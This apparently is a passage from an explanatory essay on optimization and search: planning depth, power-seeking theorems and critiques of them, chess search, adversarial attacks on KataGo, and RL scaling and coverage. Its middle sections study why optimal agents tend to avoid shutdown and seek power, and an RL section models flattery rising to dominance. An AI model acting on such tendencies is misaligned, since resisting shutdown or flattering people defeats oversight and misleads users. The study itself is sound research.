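The method assumes that the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers, so it also penalizes correct answers written in an unusual style. It works only if the network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and versions that predicted the features more accurately generally led to worse selections. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the training problems, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combined score, and 22.1% when choosing the most familiar answer regardless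 of its reward score.

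## Looking further ahead: planning depth and game search

Best-of-n compares finished answers, whereas a planner has to choose its next action before it takes the later ones, and the benefit of a good first action may appear only after many more. A planner's optimization budget is its depth, the number of steps it looks ahead.

### How deep is deep enough?

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A planner of depth h uses an exact model of its environment to find the sequence of h actions with the highest total discounted reward, ignoring everything later. It takes the first action, then plans again.

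The rewards it ignores are worth at most

γʰ + γʰ⁺¹ + γʰ⁺² + … = γʰ/(1 − γ).

Let Δ be the difference in value between the best first action and the runner-up, assuming ideal choices afterwards. Ignoring later rewards never raises the estimate for an action, and lowers it by at most γʰ/(1 − γ). The runner-up therefore can't look better than the best action once

γʰ/(1 − γ) < Δ.

This gives the following depths:

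| Discount factor | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,146 |

Many planners find the best action at a much shallower depth, but some problems need the full depth. In one example with γ = 0.9, action A gives a reward of 0.0077 immediately and nothing afterwards, while action B gives nothing for 43 steps and then 1 at every step. B is worth about 0.108, which is 0.1 more than A. A planner of depth 43 counts none of B's rewards and chooses A. At depth 44, it counts the first of them, worth 0.0108 after discounting, and chooses B.

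Each problem with a positive gap therefore has a depth beyond which the first action is always right, but again no single depth works for a whole class of problems with arbitrarily small gaps. A good score is easier to guarantee than a correct first action. With γ = 0.9 and a depth of 88, a wrong first action lowers the score by less than 0.001 in every problem, provided the agent acts ideally afterwards.

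How much computation a given depth requires depends on the environment. If every step offers two actions and no two sequences lead to the same situation, planning to depth 44 means comparing about 18 trillion sequences. If there are only a few possible situations, the planner can work backward from the last step and reuse its results, so the work grows only in proportion to the depth.

### Investments that appear at a certain depth

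Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step by working. It can instead spend five steps building a machine, earning nothing, and then earn 3 per step. Without discounting, a planner of depth h compares a total of h from working with 3(h − 5) from building the machine.

| Depth | Total from working | Total from building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |
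| 10 | 10 | 15 |

The planner works at every depth up to 7 and builds from depth 8 onward. The goal doesn't mention building, which is purely *instrumental*, meaning the agent does it only because it helps with something else. Over 100 steps, a depth-7 planner earns 100 and a depth-8 planner earns 285.

A tester who watched only the planner's actions up to depth 7 would have no warning of this change. The planner's estimates could even mislead the tester at first, because building falls further behind as the depth grows from 1 to 5. Building then starts to catch up by two units per step, so the estimates at depths 6 and 7 do give a warning.

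The depth at which the planner starts building also depends on the goal. With γ = 0.9 it starts at depth 10, and with γ below about 0.80 it never builds, because the later income is worth too little. Adding options can create more switch points. If the agent can also spend 20 steps on a larger machine that earns 10 per step, an undiscounted planner prefers the small machine from depth 8 to depth 26 and the large one from depth 27. Buying more computing power is a similar investment, so a planner may do it only if it looks far enough ahead to count the return.

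### Preparations that suit many goals

Some preparations are useful for many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines the *power* of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an ideal agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and remain there has power 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

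The tendency to keep options open can depend on depth. Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a corridor that leads to ten endings, and it stays in whichever ending it picks. All the rewards are random and independent. A planner of depth 1 compares only the rewards for being shut down and for being in the corridor, so it shuts down half the time. Without discounting, the corridor's own reward matters less as the depth grows. Eventually the agent shuts down only if the reward for being shut down is higher than the reward for any of the ten endings, which happens one time in eleven.

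The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* start from any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards, without assuming that rewards are random. In a simplified Pac-Man, for example, the game can end with a ghost killing the player, with a cherry or with an apple. If the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six arrangements. Death is best in two and a fruit in four, and the player must avoid the ghost to reach either fruit. More generally, if the possibilities after one action include a relabeled copy of the possibilities after another, at least as many arrangements favor the first action as the second. For agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, a related theorem implies that most arrangements favor avoiding shutdown when several other permanent endings are available.

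Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), prove that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as its way of choosing is *retargetable*. An agent is retargetable if, whenever a goal makes it favor the smaller set of outcomes, a fixed rearrangement of that goal makes it favor the larger set. If n different rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set. In the Pac-Man example, ideal maximizers are retargetable, and so is an agent that picks one of the endings at random, but an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its goal, is not.

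Reaching a randomly chosen ending takes skill, however. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key, and one that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If a capable learning program stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the values of the two items makes it leave to get the sword. DQN, an early deep RL program, explores too poorly to leave the first room for any of these rewards, so no swap makes it go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning programs will generally be more retargetable,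 and will therefore seek power for more of the goals people give them.

They also conjecture that a method that approaches optimal behavior in the limit will show the same tendency after some finite time. The planning bound supports this for the rearrangements of any single reward function. If γ is below 1 and no rearrangement produces a tie, the largest of their threshold depths is deep enough for all of them.

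### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

The 2021 theorems cover environments that have finitely many states and that the agent can fully observe. They also require exact copies of sets of possibilities, which irregular randomness can destroy. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges these limits but suggests that the main conclusions should hold more widely.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a problem with counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. In the corridor example, splitting shutdown into 100 states with independent rewards would raise the probability of shutdown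 from 1/11 to 100/110, or 91%.

Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as nearly the same, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 100 kinds of harmless inactivity count as one outcome, we need a reason to count the ten endings of the corridor as ten. The theorem is still correct, but its predictions about a real agent depend on which differences between states the agent's goal is likely to reflect.

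A second objection is that the count includes goals the agent doesn't have. Thorstad describes an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. Those rearrangements are the goals of other possible agents, and they matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes that not every arrangement is equally likely, because designers try to choose good reward functions, but warns that it may be hard to find a function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

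An agent that avoids shutdown also won't necessarily take power from people. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* only conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many goals, yet most people who want money wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An agent might likewise value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

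In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney uses decision trees in which an agent can assign any values to the final outcomes, and shows that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses. But in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so we can't use the result to predict what the agent will do. Tarsney argues that the result is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

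If we already know the goal, we don't need this counting. We can work out directly whether a preparation is worthwhile and how far ahead the agent has to look to discover this, as in the building example. The theorems are most useful when we know the environment but not what goal the agent will have.

### Chess programs that keep changing their move

Chess programs rarely search to the end of the game. They look a certain number of *plies* ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and estimate how good the resulting positions are. They then work backward, assuming that each player picks the best move available. Because a program usually deepens its search one ply at a time, we can record its preferred move at each depth.

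In *Crafty Goes Deep* (1997), Hyatt and Newborn measured how often the chess program Crafty switched to a new best move as it searched deeper, up to 14 plies. Heinz repeated the experiment with the program DarkThought in *DarkThought Goes Deep* (1999). At depths from 11 to 14, the programs still switched to a new best move in about 16% of searches on average. The two experiments gave no conclusive evidence that this rate would keep falling at greater depths.

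The 107 middlegame positions in *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* show the trend:

| Depth in plies | DarkThought changed its move | Crafty changed its move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 21.5% |
| 11 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 14 | 15.0% | 13.1% |

The rates for single depths are noisy. DarkThought changed its move in 13 positions at depth 12 and in 25 at depth 13. Over depths 2 to 14, each program changed its move a little more than three times per position.

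Even if the change rate falls toward zero, the choice may not settle soon. If the chance of a change at depth d were 2/d, it would be 14% at depth 14, close to the measured rates, but the program would still change its move about 4.5 more times on average between depths 14 and 140. Chess is finite, so a complete search must eventually settle on a move or a tie between moves, but we can't tell when from the first 14 plies.

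Some changes return to a move the program had chosen at a shallower depth. Heinz explains in *Experimental Results* that this typically happens when several good moves have nearly equal scores. Of DarkThought's 16 changes at depth 14 in the middlegame positions, eight went back to the move it had chosen at depth 12. But across all the positions, 30% to 50% of new best moves were ones the program had not chosen at any earlier depth. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* reports that choices were more stable in late middlegames and endgames, where the change rate was markedly lower than in the other positions from depth 9 onward.

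Deeper search also continued to improve the programs' play. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a program scored about 80% of the possible points when it searched one ply deeper than an otherwise identical opponent. The advantage shrinks as both programs search deeper, which Heinz later confirmed in 17,150 games that Fritz 6 played against itself. Guid and Bratko used more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how fast the advantage shrinks depends partly on the position and on how well the program evaluates positions.

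Estimates for unusual positions can be much less stable than averages. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used the program Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. At depth 30, White had an average advantage worth 0.33 pawns. The average and the overall spread were robust to changes in depth, but the extremes were not:

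| Search depth | Largest advantage for White, in pawns |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.89 |
| 15 | about 1.16 |
| 30 | 0.81 |
| 40 | about 0.79 |

None of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. The position that led at depth 30, with 0.81, had dropped to about 0.5 by depth 40. Barthelemy suggests that deeper search uncovers defenses that a shallower search misses. Selection probably contributes too, because the highest of 960 imperfect estimates is likely to be too high. Best-of-n favors answers that a reward model overrates for the same reason. Developers checking whether a program's evaluations have converged should therefore examine the extreme cases separately from the average.

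### A win beyond the search depth

Plaskett's Puzzle is a chess problem in which White appears to be losing but can win with a long sequence that includes a sacrifice. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish 14 on it. At depth 30, after 77 seconds, Stockfish rated White's best move at −2.84 pawns, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it rated the winning move at +3.99 and every other move at −3.16 or worse.

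The sacrifice, like building a machine, looks like a loss until the search reaches the payoff. Stockfish's stated depth also overstates how thoroughly it searched. To save time, it searches unpromising-looking moves less deeply, and the sacrifice is probably one of them. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate within 30 plies, but Stockfish found it only at a stated depth of 37. The planning bound assumes that the planner considers every sequence up to its depth, so it doesn't apply to the stated depth of such a program.

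Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily than Stockfish on a trained neural network to decide where to search, failed to find the checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Its training led it to spend 92.5% of them on a different first move and only 7.4%, or about 4.4 million, on the winning one. When Maharaj and colleagues played the winning first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million.

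For positions with few pieces, researchers can compare a program with ideal play by using an *endgame tablebase*, which lists the correct result of every such position, worked out backward from checkmate. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela on endings with three, four and five pieces, using a weaker and a stronger network, each with and without search. Even the stronger network with search made some mistakes, although these endings are tiny compared with a full game. A program's strength against human players or other programs therefore doesn't show that its moves match the ideal.

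### When deeper search chooses worse

Searching deeper can also make a program's choices worse. The computer scientist Dana Nau proved around 1980 that this happens in a large class of artificial games, and named the effect *pathology*. It occurs because a deeper search relies on more estimates, and working backward from them can amplify their errors.

In a small model of this, every position offers two moves, and each final outcome is independently a win or a loss. The proportion of wins is set so that the player to move can win about 62% of positions at every level. The program's estimate of whether a position is won is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. At the start, one move wins and the other loses, and the program picks at random if they look equally good.

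Let a be the chance that the program mistakes a won position for a lost one, and b the chance of the reverse. A position is lost if both moves leave the opponent in a won position. To recognize this, the program has to judge both of those positions correctly, so one more ply of search changes b to

1 − (1 − a)².

When a is small, this is almost 2a. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. In this game there is often only one such move, so a single error can hide the win. The same ply changes a to about

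0.76(1 − a)b + 0.24b².

The program picks the losing move with probability (a + b)/2. The middle column of the table gives this probability for the game with independent outcomes. The last column gives it for a game in which, after the first move, both moves in any position lead to the same result.

| Search depth | Wrong choices, independent outcomes | Wrong choices, similar outcomes |
|---|---|---|
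| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 36.7% | less than 0.001% |

When outcomes are similar, both moves in a won position are good, so the program has to misjudge both to miss the win. Its errors then mostly cancel as it works backward, although it chooses slightly worse moves when it searches four plies ahead than when it searches three.

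Real games are usually closer to the second case. A player who is a queen ahead will probably still be ahead after any of several reasonable moves, so neighboring positions tend to have similar values. Some lines end in checkmate within the search, which replaces an estimate with an exact result, and estimates often become more accurate as the end of the game approaches. Searching one ply deeper gives a large advantage in chess, which shows that these factors usually outweigh the amplification of errors.

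But looking further ahead can also hurt. In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau and colleagues found situations in which it led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. This doesn't contradict the planning bound, which assumes an exact model and counts only known rewards. A game program has to estimate what lies beyond its search depth, and those estimates may be wrong.

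### Training, search and weaknesses they share

Programs that learn from games can improve through either more training or more search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the tradeoff in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained programs of different sizes on boards up to nine cells wide. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much computation for search during the game.

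On each board, strength rose steadily with training and then leveled off near perfect play. Larger boards needed more computation to reach that level. While strength was still rising, a program with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones notes that the same odds would result if each player drew random numbers, with the count proportional to its computation, and the highest number won. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest number with probability 2/3. This resembles best-of-n, but the similarity doesn't show that training works by sampling.

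Ratings of playing strength summarize results against a particular set of opponents, and a program can have a serious weakness that none of them exploits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a weakness in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an opponent to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was a poor Go player in general. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without help from a computer.

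Giving KataGo more search made it harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The pathology model may explain why extra search helped so little. Independent errors can cancel, but KataGo's network seems to misjudge ring-shaped groups consistently, and searching more positions doesn't correct an error that is the same in all of them. The search has to reach the capture itself, and the adversary can keep the capture beyond KataGo's search depth until it is too late to save the ring.

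More training hasn't reliably fixed the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses: training on positions built to show the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring attack.

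## More reinforcement learning on the same reward

Extra reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy used for every decision, while extra search improves one decision at a time. Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

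### A plateau at second best

In the three-action system, A is common but worth 0, B is less common and worth 1, and C is rare and worth 2. The simplest form of RL gives each action an adjustable number, its *logit*, and picks actions with probability proportional to e^logit. Each update changes an action's logit by

step size × probability of the action × (payoff of the action − average payoff).

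With a step size of 0.1, B overtakes A after about 70 updates and reaches 90% after about 130. C has the highest payoff, but it takes more than 100,000 updates to overtake B. This is because C's update is multiplied by its probability, which is tiny and at first gets even smaller as B rises.

For most of this time the average payoff stays close to 1, half the best attainable, so someone watching the score would probably conclude that training had finished. If B is the flattering action, flattery rises above 99.9%, compared with peaks of 62% when the agent incurs a penalty for each nat of deliberation and 95% under best-of-n. Practical algorithms differ from this rule in many ways, so only the pattern carries over to them, not the numbers.

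### A curve for the score

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that predicts the results of long training runs from shorter ones. They settled on a log-sigmoid law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the computation used for RL, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), and R(C) is the share of answers that are correct on problems held out from training. R₀ is that share before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have nothing to do with the actions above.)

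The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on math problems. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. From the first half of the run, they estimated A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid at about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the model would reach 21% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run closely followed this prediction. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the model's actual performance leveled off near 0.65.

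This test was easier than it sounds, because little of the gain remained when the forecast began. The same is true of the paper's other main tests, which extended runs from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and, for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000. According to the fitted curves, these runs had already made about 90% of their gains when the forecasts began. The results are good evidence that a run's ceiling can be estimated before the run reaches it, but weaker evidence about forecasts from the early part of the curve. The law also describes only stable training, and one version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

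### The ceiling belongs to the recipe

Changing the training recipe can move the ceiling even when the reward stays the same. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.710. The margin of error was about 0.02, estimated from three repeats of one recipe. But the ceiling barely moved when Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their final recipe.

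The problems have definite answers, so a model that pursued the goal ideally would score close to 1. The plateau at 0.61 is therefore a limit of one training recipe, and there is still room to improve under the same goal.

A training recipe that scores higher early can also end with a lower score. Longer answers raised C_mid from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so progress was slower at first, but the final score was higher. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore separates changes that raise the maximum score from those that only speed up progress toward it.

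### A straight line for part of the way

Many runs end before any ceiling is visible. For these, researchers often use a log-linear law:

R(C) = R₀ + k ln(C/C_ref),

where k is the slope and C_ref is the computation at which the line passes through R₀. Each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive a line of this kind as an approximation to the part of the sigmoid that has not yet leveled off. They trained small models on human chess games and then on puzzles. Models that had seen more games before RL also improved faster during it.

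Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained the openly available language models Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 math problems, and a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems. They fitted both laws to the Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation.

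Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the math-and-code run leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were more reliable for math than for coding and planning.

The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the math-and-code run scored 46.2% at step 200, and its line rose by 6.6 points with each doubling of computation. At that rate, the line would pass 100% with about 285 times as much computation. But a ceiling estimated from a short run can also be unreliable. On the MATH500 problems, the two Qwen runs had similar scores at step 200, 87.4% and 88.3%, but their fitted ceilings were 100% and 90.4%.

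### The strategies behind the score

A rising score doesn't show how the model solves the problems, so Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers from before and after math training. They used 240 questions and collected 16 answers to each from both versions. They defined a *route* as the main strategy an answer uses, regardless of notation or arithmetic errors. One language model described and grouped the routes without information about which version wrote each answer, and another checked the results.

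Training reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 0.38 to 0.78). One coding question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a certain distance apart. The base model used binary search in eight answers, compared all pairs in six and used a third method in two. After training, all 16 answers used binary search.

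Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, the base model always compared every pair of matches, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. The base model may still be able to use these routes. If it uses a route 5% of the time, 16 samples will miss that route 44% of the time.

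Cheng and colleagues explain these shifts with a model in which the system first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Each training problem supports every strategy that solves it, and this support carries over to a new problem in proportion to how similar the two problems are. Let S be the strategies with the most total support on the new problem. After long training with a very small penalty for leaving the base distribution, the system chooses a strategy z in S with probability

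base probability of z / total base probability of S,

and never chooses a strategy outside S.

Training can raise or lower a model's chance of solving a problem without adding a new strategy. Suppose the base model tries algebra in 90% of attempts, exhaustive search in 9.9% and a symmetry argument in 0.1%, and only the symmetry argument works. If training eliminates algebra but keeps the ratio of search to symmetry, symmetry rises to 0.1/10, or 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from 64% to nearly 100%. If training leaves only algebra, that chance falls to zero.

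The theorem simplifies real training by assuming that training problems don't overlap and that the features the model uses to compare them stay fixed. Without a penalty, the theoretical model predicts even more narrowing, with only the valid strategies that were most common at the start surviving.

The model also predicts that the same training can help one system and hurt another. Math training lowered Qwen's score on a tool-use test from 30.9% to 22.7%, but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%.

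### New abilities or reweighted old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They measured Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, for several families of models on math, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 kept falling.

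Pass@1 can rise while Pass@256 falls if training makes a model better at easy problems and worse at hard ones. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 100% and 0%, average Pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, but average Pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

The base models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this analysis covered only two problems.

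By contrast, Liu and others (2025) reported that prolonged RL, using a method called ProRL, produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. According to Khatri and colleagues, this work trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Coverage improved on tasks including puzzles that the base model had done poorly on.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns:

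| Model and training | Task | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, math | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, math | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, math | BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Qwen, math and code | CodeContests | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
| Gemma, math | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, math | BoxNet (planning) | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

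The AIME changes for Qwen are weak evidence because each comes from only two problems, most of which were solved just one to three times in 1,024 attempts. Other changes are too large to be sampling noise. The base Qwen model solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after math-and-code training it failed every attempt. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from no successes to 749.

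The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every text some probability, however small, so in a strict sense RL only changes the probabilities of texts the model could already produce. But zero successes in 1,024 attempts suggest a success rate below about 0.3%, and Gemma ended at 73%. Anyone limited to 1,024 attempts would reasonably call that a new ability.

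*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses often outweigh gains. Training typically samples only about eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the model could almost certainly already solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further updates on that problem can't expand coverage, but they still concentrate the model on the answers it already gives most often. Between passes 5 and 20 through the training data, average Pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

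The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their update rule makes wrong answers less likely even when there is no right answer to reinforce, which standard GRPO does not do.

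Other studies also found both gains and losses. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with standard RL lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Shen and colleagues found that RL on easy chess puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

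*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still holds that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base distribution contains. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also favor the view that RL reweights what the base model can already do. They found that the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed during training, which supports this view. Pass@256 also rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in their experiment, but this doesn't support it, because the gain includes problems the base model had failed to solve.

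Reweighting explains most of what researchers have measured, including many gains in coverage. Even so, more training can expand or shrink the range of practical abilities, depending on the base model, the training problems and how rare success was at the start.

### Skills that appear after long flat training

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL could teach a skill that the base model seemed to lack entirely. They invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions. On one family of puzzles, the base model solved no puzzle in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because there were no successes to reinforce.

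They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, but the model was now close enough for the strict reward to work. After they switched back to it, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The reward changed once in that experiment, but not at the jump. A second experiment kept one reward throughout. The model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and the base model could already solve a few of the easier problems. During training, the model's success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

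A jump like this doesn't require a sudden change in how the model learns. Apply the simple update rule to a problem where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If p is the chance of success, each update raises it by about

2 × step size × p²(1 − p)².

Progress is very slow when p is small. If p starts at 0.1%, the rise to 10% takes more than 97% of the updates needed to reach 90%. Scaling the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, only lowers that share to 84%. Sun and colleagues' results may have other causes, but steady growth from a very low starting point would produce a similar pattern.

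A flat score can also stay flat however long training continues. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several algorithms meant for this situation on a graph-search task. None worked, but changing the training data did. The choice of data also matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, practice on one related family of puzzles led to success on the target family, while practice on another of similar difficulty did not.

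### Hide-and-seek

An earlier experiment produced a series of new strategies under one reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using objects.

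| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
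| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Someone who stopped training at 300 million episodes would have seen nearly 200 million episodes without a major new strategy and could easily have concluded that behavior had settled.

The reward reflected these changes poorly. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the final defense, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues could follow the stages more clearly by measuring how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked.

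However, each team's opponents were learning too, so the strategy that scored best changed whenever the other team improved, even though the scoring rule stayed fixed. For example, locking the ramps had no value until the seekers learned to use them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent training alone in a fixed environment would go through a similar series of strategies.

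## Traits that training spreads without naming them

The hide-and-seek agents got no reward for locking ramps, but they learned to do it because it helped them win. Training can also spread habits that don't help, if they tend to accompany behavior that does. Animal breeding can have the same effect. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that RL can affect language models in the same way. They define *trait hitchhiking* as the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target.

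### The Price equation

Consider a single training step. Let s(x) be the amount of a trait in output x, and let the weight ω(x) be the output's new probability divided by its old one. An output that becomes twice as likely has a weight of 2. The average weight under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities have to add up to one. (This assumes that the step gives no probability to outputs that had none before.) The new average of the trait is E[ωs], where E is the average under the old policy, so the change is

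E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

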